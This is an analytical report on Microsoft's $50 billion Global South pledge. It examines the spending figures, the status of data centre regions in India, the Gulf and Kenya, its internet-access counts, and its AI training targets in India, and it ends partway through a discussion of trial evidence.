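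The amounts per person differ widely. The $17.5 billion for India is about $12 per person over four years, while the $7.9 billion for the UAE is about $700 per person. Roughly 3.9 billion people live in the Global South outside India, China and the four Gulf states. They would get between $5 and $8 each if they received all the remaining money plus what is left of the older pledges to Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.

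A data centre can serve people in other countries, so these figures don't show exactly who benefits. Microsoft's research lab in Abu Dhabi, for example, has worked on AI for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Microsoft says it has difficulty keeping pace with demand in the UAE, which suggests local customers will use much of the new capacity.

#### Does the total require any new decisions?

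The pledges show that Microsoft's spending in the Global South is likely to rise. Those active in fiscal 2025 came to less than $6 billion that year, even if each is counted for the full twelve months. In calendar 2026, the active pledges come to about $10.3 billion, mainly because India's two pledges overlap, raising its annual amount from $1.5 billion to $5.9 billion. That is about as much as Microsoft spent in the entire Global South in fiscal 2025. If Microsoft is still investing in Global South countries without pledges, its 2026 total should be well above $10 billion. Part of the increase may only reflect the running costs included in the India pledge.

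These figures also suggest another way to arrive at $50 billion. Microsoft spent a little over $10 billion in the South in fiscal 2025, and the country pledges account for at most $6 billion of that. The other $4 billion or so went to places or purposes without a published sum. If this other spending continues for four years, it will add about $16.6 billion to the $31.7 billion of existing pledges, for a total of about $48 billion.

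The match may be a coincidence, and the figures behind it are rough, but Microsoft could have announced the $50 billion without increasing its planned spending. In that case, some of the $18 billion to $26 billion it had not announced before would already have been in its plans.

Adding the $50 billion to Microsoft's earlier country pledges would count at least India's $17.5 billion twice, and probably a good deal more. The money is still real even if Microsoft had already announced it, and India's pledge was a large increase only two months before the summit.

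### How large is this for Microsoft?

Microsoft's total capital expenditure has grown so fast that $50 billion no longer looks large for the company. It planned to invest $80 billion in AI in fiscal 2025, according to Neowin's *Microsoft to pump $3 billion in India-based AI and cloud infrastructure*. Its quarterly reports for that year add up to about $88 billion in capital expenditure, including some leases. The total for fiscal 2026 was about $145 billion. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood forecast about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

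Only the data centre part of the Global South money is comparable with these figures, because grants and discounts are not capital expenditure. The last column shows $8 billion a year as a share of the worldwide total.

| Period | Worldwide capital expenditure | $8 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (to June 2025) | $88 billion | 9% |
| Fiscal 2026 (to June 2026) | $145 billion | 5.5% |
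| Calendar 2026 (forecast) | $170 billion | 4.7% |

The first row uses what Microsoft says it spent. The other two rows assume that spending on data centres for the South stayed at $8 billion, but Microsoft has not said whether it did. To keep the South's share at 9%, Microsoft would have to invest about $15 billion there in calendar 2026. At that rate, the data centres alone would cost more than $60 billion over four years.

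Hood also expects Microsoft's worldwide capital expenditure to exceed $50 billion in the last three months of 2026, about as much as the company is on pace to invest in the Global South by the end of the decade. The $10 billion for the Gulf equals about three weeks of Microsoft's capital spending in 2026. In *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, Warner (2026) calls the Gulf plan "a drop in the bucket" compared with global AI spending, but also treats it as a vote of confidence in a region at war.

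Growth in Microsoft's capital expenditure has slowed sharply. The company spent $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. In the next quarter it spent $45.2 billion, 30% more than a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Hood expects growth to accelerate again in the first half of 2027.

#### Why the shares are only approximate

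Microsoft has lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 twice without giving up any planned capacity. The forecast was $190 billion until July, when an accounting change reduced it to about $175 billion, as CFO Dive explains. Microsoft now assumes that its data centres and office buildings will last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which are not part of capital expenditure. Delays at other companies that supply Microsoft with computing capacity further reduced the forecast to $170 billion. Without the accounting change, the South's share would be closer to 4.3% than 4.7%.

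The accounting change could also affect the figure for the South. Smith and Crampton don't say whether their $8 billion includes leased data centres. If Microsoft leases more of its sites in the South, its reported capital expenditure there could fall while computing power rises.

Part of the worldwide increase comes from higher prices, especially for memory and storage, so doubling spending doesn't buy twice as many chips. Higher prices also reduce what $8 billion can buy in India or Brazil. If Microsoft keeps spending the same dollar amount in the Global South while chip prices rise, it will add less computing power there each year.

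People in Nairobi can use an AI system that runs in Ireland, with a slight delay, and much of the capacity that Microsoft builds in the United States serves customers elsewhere or trains new models. The South's small share of the spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it gets a small share of the service. Still, its share of the spending is far below its share of AI users, which is about two-thirds by Microsoft's averages. Many of those users are in China, where people mostly use Chinese companies' products, but even without China the South's share of users is far higher than its 5% or 9% of the spending.

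The comparison also shows that the target is undemanding, since Microsoft could reach $50 billion even if the Global South's share of its data centre spending fell by half. A company that wanted to narrow the gap would presumably aim to raise that share, or at least report it.

### How could anyone check the pledge?

Outsiders cannot verify the $50 billion with what Microsoft has published. They would need at least the following:

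- the start and end dates, and a list of the countries that Microsoft counts;
- yearly spending for each country, with separate figures for data centres, running costs, shares in other companies, and grants;
- the method for valuing donated and discounted products;
- a statement of which earlier pledges the total includes.

Microsoft has shown that it can provide most of this. In its UAE announcement, it separated past from future spending and divided each into capital and running costs. It also criticized "a rhetorical race to announce ever larger, sky-high numbers" in the technology industry and promised to be open about the details. Three months later, Smith and Crampton announced the much larger $50 billion figure with far less detail.

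Microsoft's disclosures for the Gulf have since become less precise. In September 2026 Smith said the company could not break down the $10 billion by country or project, partly for security reasons. That is understandable, because attacks had hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE during the war. But security doesn't explain the lack of yearly totals for the Global South as a whole, which would not reveal where any data centre is.

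In their prepared remarks at Microsoft's results presentations in July and October 2026, Nadella and Hood gave worldwide capital expenditure but no figure for the Global South. Nadella said the company had added 88 data centres in fiscal 2026 and another 24 across five continents in the following quarter, but he didn't say how many were in the South. The Reuters report on the Gulf plan doesn't connect the plan's $10 billion with the $50 billion. Microsoft publishes running counts for its internet access and training targets, so publishing one for the $50 billion would not be unusual.

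Outside evidence can help only a little. Satellite pictures show whether a data centre exists but not what is inside it, and roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Microsoft's Indian businesses have to file annual accounts, but they also develop software for the parent company, and the accounts would not separate out the AI programme. National statistics on foreign investment rarely name companies.

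The easiest improvement would be for Microsoft to publish the blog post's two figures again for fiscal 2026, which ended in June. If the new total is below $10 billion, Microsoft is behind even the slowest schedule that reaches $50 billion by 2030. At $12.5 billion a year, it would be on course to reach $50 billion by the end of 2029. A total of $14 billion or more would suggest that the India pledge has added to Microsoft's other spending in the Global South rather than displaced it.

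## Which data centres and internet connections are being built?

Data centres are easier to check than spending, because Microsoft publishes a list of where its cloud services are open. Since the New Delhi summit, it has opened a large site in the Indian city of Hyderabad. It promised to open another in Saudi Arabia in November 2026, but still listed it as "coming soon" on 28 November. A geothermal-powered project in Kenya has stalled. Most of the other main sites were running before Microsoft announced the programme.

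The first part of the programme also covers internet access. Microsoft says it has reached 117 million people in Africa, but it doesn't explain what counts as reaching someone.

### What a local data centre region changes

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a region is a group of data centres that customers use as one location. Many newer regions have three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network equipment, so that a fire or power cut in one zone doesn't stop the others. The *Azure regions list* shows which regions have not opened yet and which have restricted access, for example because they only provide backup within a country.

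A local region shortens the delay between a request and its answer. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The round trip from Riyadh to Amsterdam is about 9,300 kilometres in a straight line, so it takes at least 47 milliseconds, and real cables take longer routes. The minimum for a round trip to the new Saudi region is about 4 milliseconds. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice the difference, but it matters more for voice assistants, payments and programs that send dozens of requests one after another.

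For many organisations, where they store data matters more than speed. Some countries restrict banks, hospitals and ministries from sending certain records abroad, so a local region may let these customers use the cloud for the first time. A local region doesn't necessarily keep all their data in the country, though. In its August announcement for Saudi Arabia, Microsoft (2026) offers local hosting only for "eligible workloads and data". Azure also has a "global" option for AI models, under which Microsoft stores a customer's data in the chosen region but may process requests wherever it has spare capacity. Customers who need local processing need to check that it is available for the model they want.

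More local computing power could also lower prices. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32. These figures come from Signwl, a company that tracks cloud prices, and appear in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Signwl's chief executive, Sarah Rees, blames Africa's higher price on limited supply and expensive energy. At those prices, an African start-up that is free to send its data abroad can save nearly half by renting a chip elsewhere.

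People can use most AI products without a data centre in their country. In a study that Microsoft sponsored, the research firm IDC estimated that Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers would generate $44 billion in new revenue for the Saudi economy between 2027 and 2030. Even that study attributed only about 13.4% of the total, or $5.9 billion, to the new Saudi data centre region. Most of the rest presumably doesn't depend on where the servers are.

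### Which regions are running?

The table covers the main projects in countries where Microsoft has made large pledges, along with Qatar and Kuwait.

| Site | State in late 2026 | Timing and expansion |
|---|---|---|
| India: Pune, Chennai and Mumbai | Running | Open since 2015 |
| India: Hyderabad | Running | Announced in March 2022, open by August 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia: Eastern Province | Built, but "coming soon" on 28 November | Announced in February 2023, promised for November 2026 |
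| UAE: Dubai and Abu Dhabi | Running, with an expansion under way | Open since 2019; another 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Qatar: Doha | Running | Open since 2022 |
| Kuwait | Announced | Microsoft stated its intention in 2025 |
| Malaysia: Kuala Lumpur area | Running | Announced in April 2021, open since May 2025 |
| Malaysia: Johor Bahru | Under construction | Planned as Microsoft's largest region in Southeast Asia |
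| Indonesia: Jakarta area | Running | Announced in February 2021, open since May 2025 |
| Mexico: Querétaro | Running | Announced in February 2020, open since May 2024 |
| Brazil: São Paulo state | Running, with a pledged expansion | Open since 2014 |
| South Africa: Johannesburg and Cape Town | Running, with a pledged expansion | Open since 2019 |
| Kenya: Olkaria | Stalled | Announced in May 2024 |

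The data centre regions in Mexico, Indonesia, Kuala Lumpur and Hyderabad each opened four to four and a half years after Microsoft announced them. At that pace, a region first announced after the New Delhi summit would not open until 2030, so new regions that open before then will mostly be ones Microsoft had planned before the summit. Microsoft can add servers to existing sites more quickly, which favours countries that already have a region.

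The only African regions on the list are in South Africa, and none of the countries in the table is in the World Bank's low-income group. People in poorer countries can use these regions from abroad, but they don't get the benefit of local storage.

The list of open regions does not include their size. A data centre's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts, but Microsoft rarely publishes this figure for a region. A region with three zones could be a few modest buildings or several large campuses, so it is hard to compare what India, Brazil and Indonesia are getting.

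#### India and Malaysia

Microsoft's Hyderabad cloud region, India South Central, is its fourth in India, according to *Microsoft launches fourth cloud region in India as AI demand accelerates* (Hsiao, 7 August 2026). Microsoft said in December 2025 that the region would be its largest in India and promised to open it in mid-2026, so it opened roughly on schedule. It is the clearest addition to the company's infrastructure in the Global South since the summit, although Microsoft had been planning it for more than four years.

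Microsoft's cloud region near Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, offers nearly 200 services. *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is building another in the southern city of Johor Bahru. Johor Bahru lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, where land and power for data centres are scarce. The new region's name, Southeast Asia 3, also suggests Microsoft intends it for customers well beyond Malaysia.

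#### Saudi Arabia

Microsoft finished building all three zones of its Saudi data centre region by December 2024 and expected to open them in 2026, according to w.media's *Microsoft completes construction of Saudi Arabia data center region* (2024). In February 2026 it narrowed the date to the fourth quarter (Microsoft, 2026), and at the end of August it said they would open in November. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) repeated that date in *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026).

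The software company آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026) reports that the region, in Dammam, was still marked "coming soon" on the public list of regions on 28 November. It also cites an August reply on Microsoft's question forum in which a moderator called the fourth quarter a target rather than a confirmed date. Microsoft often updates such pages on the day a region opens, so the region had probably not opened by 28 November, but this doesn't prove a delay.

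The two years between finished buildings and paying customers show that "construction complete" doesn't mean a region is ready to use. Microsoft still has to install and test servers and network equipment, and it hasn't explained why the gap is so long. When the region opens, it will give Saudi customers another choice of local cloud, alongside the regions Google and Oracle already run in the country.

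### The UAE and American export licences

Microsoft needs permission from the US government to install the best AI chips in its own data centres in the UAE. Under rules tightened in 2023, companies need a Commerce Department licence to ship advanced chips to the Gulf states, mainly because American officials fear that China could obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42, Microsoft's main partner in the UAE, attracted particular scrutiny because of its earlier ties to China.

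Microsoft received licences to ship Nvidia chips to the UAE under both the Biden and Trump administrations. By November 2025, the first licences had allowed it to build up computing power equal to 21,500 A100 chips, according to its UAE announcement. Licences approved in September 2025 allow it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400, which would raise the total to 81,900. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* greatly overstates this total by giving it in H100s, which are much faster chips. It also says Microsoft expected to obtain more licences within a year.

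Microsoft uses the A100, a chip from 2020, only as a unit of measurement. The newly licensed chips are Nvidia GB300s. Based on published speeds, each GB300 processor is as fast as roughly 8 to 12 A100s, depending on the type of calculation, so the 60,400 A100 equivalents equal about 5,000 to 7,500 GB300 processors.

The newly licensed GB300s would use only a small part of the data centre capacity that Microsoft plans. Microsoft is working with Khazna, a data centre company owned by G42, to add 200 megawatts in the UAE by 2026, according to Nukta. The GB300s would need 10 to 15 megawatts, at about 2 kilowatts per processor including the rest of the server. Even if ordinary cloud servers take much of the space, Microsoft would need many more licences to fill the rest with AI chips. The US government therefore has a large say in how much AI computing the expansion provides.

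In return for access to the chips, Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement in April 2024, drawn up in consultation with both governments. It requires them to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity and technology transfer. They must also check who their customers are. Without these checks, a company in China could rent the chips over the internet without importing any. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system with auditing standards.

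Microsoft's $15.2 billion for the UAE does not include Stargate UAE, a planned campus that President Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

### What happened to the Kenyan project?

Microsoft and G42 announced the Kenyan data centre in May 2024. They planned to build it at Olkaria, a volcanic area where Kenya already produces geothermal power, and to use it for a new East African region of Azure. Work had not begun by September 2025, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*. The project had therefore stalled before the New Delhi summit, and Smith and Crampton don't mention it in their blog post.

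Kenya's president, William Ruto, blames the power supply. He said the data centre would need a third of the country's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that running it would mean switching off half the country. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, told allAfrica that the companies wanted to start with 100 megawatts and later expand to 1,000.

Kenya could not promise the full expansion because it would have been too large for the grid. Kenyans use about 2,400 megawatts at peak times, which leaves only about 600 to spare. But the first stage needed just 100 megawatts, about 3% of installed capacity, so a lack of power doesn't explain why the companies didn't start with it.

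A disagreement over money is a better explanation. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to guarantee that it would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as they wanted. Under such a guarantee, the state would have to pay even if ministries and businesses used less than expected. Okoth gives a similar account and says taxpayers would have carried the liability for a private investment. For the companies, the guarantee would have reduced the risk of building far ahead of demand. One industry estimate put the load of all data centres in East Africa at 30 megawatts in 2025, so the first stage alone would have been more than three times as large.

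It isn't clear whether the project has been abandoned. In May 2026 John Tanui, a senior official at Kenya's information ministry, said it was still active and talks about its size were continuing. allAfrica wrote in June that it "did not proceed". In August *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, 2026) described the "suspension of a flagship Kenyan project", almost certainly this one. In September Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre the company's "most stalled African project". A smaller version still seems possible, but there is no sign that construction has started.

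### The war in the Gulf and the new cables

The Iran war has done far more visible damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf than to Microsoft's plans. Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain site after Iranian attacks, according to ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026). Neither ServerNews nor Warner reports damage to a Microsoft site. Microsoft kept its fourth-quarter date for the Saudi region during the war and announced the larger Gulf plan in September.

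The attacks exposed a weakness in the design of cloud regions. Three zones with separate power supplies protect customers well against fires and technical faults, but less well in a war, because all three are usually in or around the same city. A customer can keep a second copy of its data in another region, but the new Saudi region will be Microsoft's only one in the country, so the copy would have to go abroad. A ministry may have chosen a local region precisely to avoid that. In India, a customer can keep both copies in the country, hundreds of kilometres apart.

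Microsoft has responded by promising Gulf governments more help with cybersecurity and keeping their services running, and it is working on a new approach to the physical security of its data centres. It will also pay for the undersea and overland cables it announced in September. ServerNews describes the $400 million for these cables as additional to the $10 billion for the Gulf.

The cables are meant as backup, because most of the undersea cables between Europe and the Gulf pass through the Red Sea, where repairs are difficult and one accident can damage several at once. When cables there broke in September 2025, Microsoft warned Azure customers of slower connections through the Middle East. An overland cable across the Arabian Peninsula could carry traffic around that bottleneck. It would cross countries that the war has also affected, but having several routes matters more than finding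 a perfectly safe one.

These cables will help data centres and network companies that already have good connections, but they won't bring a signal to a village that has none. Someone still has to build the "last mile", meaning the local masts, radio links or fibre that connect homes, schools and phones to the wider network.

### Has Microsoft connected 250 million people?

Microsoft usually relies on partners to build these local networks. They include Cassava Technologies, which owns a large fibre network in Africa, and Mawingu, an internet provider that serves rural Kenya. Microsoft aims to bring internet access to 250 million people in "unserved and underserved" communities, including 100 million in Africa.

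Microsoft has met the African part of the goal, by its own count. Smith and Crampton put the number there at 117 million, a figure the company first published in November 2025. They don't give a worldwide total, but write that Microsoft is "closing in on" 250 million and will report its progress soon. As of February 2026, then, the company had not claimed to have met the full goal, which it set in December 2022 with a deadline of the end of 2025. If the African figure was still 117 million, the other 133 million would have to come from Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

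#### Coverage and use

Smith and Crampton don't say whether the 117 million people use the internet or only have access to it. If a new mast covered a village of 5,000 people and only 800 of them bought a data plan, Microsoft could still say that it had extended access to 5,000 people.

The difference is especially large in Africa. The GSMA, an association of mobile operators, estimated that 27% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used mobile internet in 2023. Another 60% lived within range of a mobile broadband network but didn't use it, often because they couldn't afford a phone or data, or lacked the skills. Only 13% lived out of range. If the 117 million are people within range, and they go online at the same rate as others within range there, about 36 million use the internet. Some of those may have already been online through another provider.

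Microsoft's figure of 117 million probably measures coverage rather than use. About 38% of Africans, or between 500 and 600 million people, used the internet in 2024, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. If Microsoft and its partners had brought 117 million users online, they would account for about a fifth of Africa's internet users. That is hard to believe of a programme that works through a limited number of partners, many of them small.

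The word "underserved" adds to the uncertainty because it can include people who already have a slow or expensive connection, as well as those with no signal, who are unserved. A new network may bring people who are already connected lower prices or enough speed for video lessons, which is a real benefit but doesn't increase the number of internet users.

It is also unclear how much of the expansion is due to Microsoft. Cassava sells network capacity to other companies and would have built some of its fibre without Microsoft's help. Microsoft could count everyone a network reaches even if it paid only a small part of the cost. To work out its contribution, outsiders would need to know what it paid each partner and which areas would otherwise have gone without service.

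Even a total above 250 million would therefore not show how many people had gone online because of the programme. Network companies already know how many customers they have and how many of them connect each month. Microsoft could publish those numbers alongside the number of people within range, and ideally the price of a basic data plan.

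## What has Microsoft promised on AI training in India, and what does the training achieve?

Microsoft has promised to give 20 million people in India "essential AI skills" by 2030. It says it had trained 5.6 million by November 2025, so it can probably meet the goal at about half the pace it reached that year. But its courses last from one day to one year, and the company has published little about what people learned or whether the training changed their work.

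Training is in the second part of the Global South programme, along with donated and discounted software. Microsoft runs both through Elevate, an internal organisation that replaced Microsoft Philanthropies in July 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* reported that Elevate was planned to have about 300 staff, so partners have to do most of the teaching.

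Elevate plans to donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology worldwide over five years, or about $0.8 billion a year. Microsoft says that in one year it invested over $2 billion in technology and skills programmes in the Global South alone, so discounts and training costs probably make up much of the $2 billion.

### Two goals of 20 million

Microsoft has a worldwide goal and an Indian goal with the same number, and they are easy to confuse.

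Microsoft aims for 20 million people worldwide to earn an AI credential. The credentials range from "foundational fluency to advanced technical training". When Microsoft (2025) launched Elevate in July, it promised to reach this goal "in the next two years", which meant by mid-2027. In January 2026 it again wrote "in the next two years", and in February Smith and Crampton gave the date as 2028, at least six months after the original deadline.

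The Indian goal dates from December 2025 and runs to 2030. Its phrase "essential AI skills" could mean almost anything. The goal includes no mention of credentials, which an employer can check even if the course was easy.

Elevate runs the Indian training too, so an Indian who earns a credential before the 2028 deadline could count towards both goals. Microsoft doesn't say whether it counts such people twice. If it does, the two goals together cover fewer than 40 million people.

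### How the Indian goal doubled

Microsoft started its Indian programme, ADVANTA(I)GE India, in February 2024, aiming to train two million people by 2025 (Microsoft, 2024). The plan was aimed at students, job seekers and women, with 5,000 instructors to teach 100,000 women outside the largest cities (Nagpaul, 2024, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says 'AI is really in the air now'*). Microsoft passed the two-million target in under a year and has raised it twice since.

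| Goal set | People | Deadline | Pace needed | Pace already reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2 million | 2025 | About 1 million a year | – |
| January 2025 | 10 million | 2030 | 2 million a year | 2.4 million in under a year |
| December 2025 | 20 million | 2030 | 2.9 million a year | 5.6 million in ten months |

Both increases set a slower pace than Microsoft had just achieved. In January 2025 it gave itself five years to train ten million people, Chen (2025) reported in *From civil servants to college students, Indians are getting trained in AI*. By November it was training about 560,000 a month. At that rate it would have passed ten million around July 2026, years early, so the original goal meant little by the time Microsoft doubled it.

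If the 5.6 million count towards the 20 million, as in the last row of the table, Microsoft has 14.4 million people left to train in the five years from 2026 to 2030, or about 2.9 million a year. If it started from zero in 2026, it would need to train four million a year, which is still almost 30% below the 2025 figure.

The 5.6 million people Microsoft has trained probably count toward its new goal. In December the company described that goal as a doubling of its January commitment and reported the 5.6 million as progress on it. At the New Delhi summit, Amanda Craig, who works on Microsoft's AI policy, presented the doubled goal as a result of having trained so many people already, as Panda reported in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

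Smith and Crampton say Microsoft trained 5.6 million people in 2025, but TelecomLive's *Microsoft announces major update on India’s AI-skilling programme* shows that it had already reached that number in November, after ten months. The full-year total may well have been higher. At that pace, Microsoft would reach 20 million in early 2028.

A slower pace needn't be bad if it comes from longer courses, which take more time and money per person. But the goal doesn't require them, so Microsoft could also meet it early with short courses and then stop.

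### Two million teachers

In February 2026 Microsoft added Elevate for Educators, a scheme through which it wants to reach two million teachers in 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and colleges by 2030 (Microsoft, 2026). The teachers count towards the overall goal of 20 million people, so the scheme did not raise that goal.

The table compares these targets with national totals. The totals for schools, teachers and pupils come from the education ministry's school census for 2024–25 and are close to Microsoft's figures of nearly 10 million educators and over 200 million students. The number of workers is a rough estimate.

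| | Target | India's total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 2 million | 10.1 million | 20% |
| Schools and institutes reached | 200,000 | 1.47 million schools | 14% |
| Institutions with AI labs or academies | 25,000 | 1.47 million schools | 2% |
| Students who benefit | 8 million | 247 million pupils | 3% |
| Everyone trained under the Indian goal | 20 million | About 600 million workers | 3% |

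The shares are slightly too high because the targets include colleges and vocational institutes, which the school totals leave out. Even so, training one teacher in five would be a large achievement, far larger in proportion than anything else in the Indian plan.

Microsoft's target of eight million students is strangely small beside its target of two million teachers. That is four students per teacher, while Indian schools have about 24. If every trained teacher used AI lessons with 24 pupils, the scheme would reach nearly 50 million. Microsoft may be counting only students at the 25,000 institutions where it plans to help set up labs, training academies and other facilities. That would average 320 students per institution, a believable size for a school or college.

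#### Who delivers it

Microsoft has recruited most of the national bodies that matter for this kind of training:

- The Central Board of Secondary Education sets national school exams.
- The National Council of Educational Research and Training writes model curricula and textbooks.
- The All India Council for Technical Education regulates engineering and other technical colleges.
- The National Council for Vocational Education and Training regulates vocational qualifications.
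- The Directorate General of Training oversees vocational institutes for the skills ministry.

State education and skills departments will also take part. They may matter most, since state governments run most public schools and decide when teachers can leave their classes for training. The first schools to adopt the scheme include all 75 of Delhi's government-run CM Shri schools.

Microsoft divides the work into credentials, a community in which teachers share advice, and "capacity", its word for the labs, academies and local AI ambassadors. It wants institutions to prepare before they bring AI tools into classrooms, which is sensible because many schools aren't ready. In the 2024–25 census, only about 65% of Indian schools had computers and 63% had an internet connection. A teacher at a school without these can still use AI on a phone to plan lessons, but can't do much with it in class.

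India is adding AI and computational thinking (breaking a problem into steps that a computer could follow) to the school curriculum from the third grade in the current academic year. Teachers therefore need some training whether or not Microsoft provides it. This makes Microsoft's scheme more useful, but it also makes the scheme's effect harder to isolate.

Other companies also offer training. In June 2026 the state of Maharashtra signed a letter of intent with Google to train more than 400,000 teachers over 18 months, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers*. That one state's figure is a fifth of Microsoft's target for all of India. A teacher who takes both courses could appear in both companies' totals, and would gain less from the second course than from the first.

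Microsoft has never run this scheme on the scale it plans for India, where it wants to reach two million teachers by the end of 2030. Microsoft says its worldwide community for educators has a little over 100,000 members, about a twentieth of that target. In the Philippines, the same scheme aims to give credentials to 2,000 teachers by May 2027 (Gadgets Magazine, *2,000 FILIPINO TEACHERS WILL EARN AI LITERACY CREDENTIALS FROM MICROSOFT AND DEPED*, 2026). To meet the Indian target, Microsoft and its partners have to train more than 34,000 teachers a month.

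### What does "trained" mean?

Microsoft counts 5.6 million people as trained, but in its announcements of that figure it doesn't set a minimum number of hours or mention a test. The courses it describes differ greatly.

Chen describes a one-day course for civil servants in the state of Uttar Pradesh that covers AI, office software and cybersecurity. Some attendees have never heard of AI. Microsoft's *ADVANTA(I)GE INDIA* page advertises free sessions on Copilot, writing prompts and security, run by the company's commercial training partners.

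One of the longest courses is a one-year "micro-degree" for vocational students, called AI Programming Assistant. It takes 1,600 hours and covers Python programming, data science, computer vision, databases and communication skills. According to Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact*, just over 350 students had trained in it at 33 government institutes. They are about one in 16,000 of the 5.6 million.

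A micro-degree takes about as long as 230 one-day courses, but a headcount includes each student once, whichever they take. Microsoft could therefore raise its total fastest by offering more short courses. A short course may be enough for many people, such as clerks who write letters and have no use for computer vision. But readers can't tell from the total whether India is gaining programmers or people who have seen one demonstration of Copilot.

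#### Attendance, certificates and exams

A certificate can mean that someone attended, finished an online module, passed a quiz or passed a supervised exam. Microsoft's professional certifications require an exam, so employers in the software industry take them seriously. Many other certificates require much less. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, an Indian university, "trained and certified" more than 3,600 schoolteachers through six online sessions over two editions, according to The Pioneer's *Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham trains 3,600 teachers in AI* (2026). If the editions were equal in length, each teacher needed only three sessions for a certificate.

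Microsoft has developed a credential for teachers with ISTE+ASCD, an American association of educators, and planned to release it between May and July 2026. The credential follows an AI literacy framework from the OECD, the European Commission and Code.org, which at least gives governments something outside Microsoft to compare the course with. For India, Microsoft has also promised credentials that match national frameworks, but its headline target is still to train two million teachers, and it has not said how many credentials it aims to award.

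Microsoft's target for Indonesia is stricter in that Microsoft (2026) aimed for 500,000 "certified" people there by the end of the year. The Indian goal would be easier to judge if Microsoft reported how many people enrolled, finished and passed a test.

#### Who took the courses

Microsoft said that 65% of the first 2.4 million people it trained in India were women and 74% came from smaller cities, as People Matters' *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India, train 10 million people* reported. These are impressive shares in a country where women are less likely than men to use the internet or have a paid job.

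The announcements of the 5.6 million give no such breakdown by sex, place or course, and this larger group may differ from the earlier one. To train more than twice as many people in ten months, Microsoft may have relied more on online courses, which could favour people who already had a computer and a good connection. The micro-degree reserves at least half its places for women, but it is far too small to noticeably change the overall share of women.

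### What have trainees gained?

In December 2025 Microsoft said its Indian training had "enabled over 125,000 individuals with jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities", about 2.2% of the 5.6 million trainees. Many trainees were students or already had jobs, so the low percentage doesn't in itself mean the training failed. But an "opportunity" could be an interview or a place on a start-up course, and some of the 125,000 would have found work anyway.

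Economists deal with this by offering a course to a random selection of applicants and comparing them with the rest. In a 2017 review of such trials in developing countries, David McKenzie of the World Bank found that vocational training raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average, so only two or three of every 100 people offered a course found a job they would not otherwise have had. Those courses typically lasted weeks or months. If Microsoft's training had created 125,000 jobs, its mostly unspecified mix of courses would have worked almost as well as full vocational training. The figure much more likely includes many jobs that the training did not create.

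The micro-degree has the best reported results. At the institute in Indore, almost 90% of students found jobs through campus recruitment. But institutes average only 11 students each, so that may mean about ten people, and Microsoft gives no rate for the other 32 institutes. A recruiter at the staffing company Quess Corp said the students it hires start on 15,000 to 20,000 rupees a month ($169 to $225). That is at or slightly below the average for regular salaried jobs in India, a little over 20,000 rupees in 2024. It is decent pay for young people in their first formal job, but the jobs are ordinary entry-level work rather than AI industry roles.

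Short courses may help people more in the jobs they already have. Raghavendra Pratap Singh, a civil servant who took the one-day course, told Chen that a letter that used to take an hour now takes 40 to 45 minutes. He writes seven or eight letters a day, so he could be saving about two hours a day. Singh also said his letters were better because AI caught points he might have missed. This is one user's account in a story published by Microsoft, but the time saving is plausible, and Microsoft could easily check it by timing a few hundred officials before and after the course.

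Some of the company's other numbers are much weaker. On its ADVANTA(I)GE page, Microsoft advertises that Microsoft-certified IT professionals "perform 26% better". People who choose to sit a professional exam may already have been better workers, and the figure has little bearing on someone who attends a free session on prompts. For Indonesia, Microsoft cites an IDC estimate that each dollar spent on AI training could generate $75 of new value. The estimate is a forecast for 2030 that depends on companies adopting AI, so it isn't evidence of what training has achieved.

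### What do trials show?

#### Pupils and teachers

In Nigeria, the World Bank tested an after-school programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot to practise English. Microsoft quotes a preliminary finding that pupils gained "about 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly two years of typical learning", in six weeks. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile.

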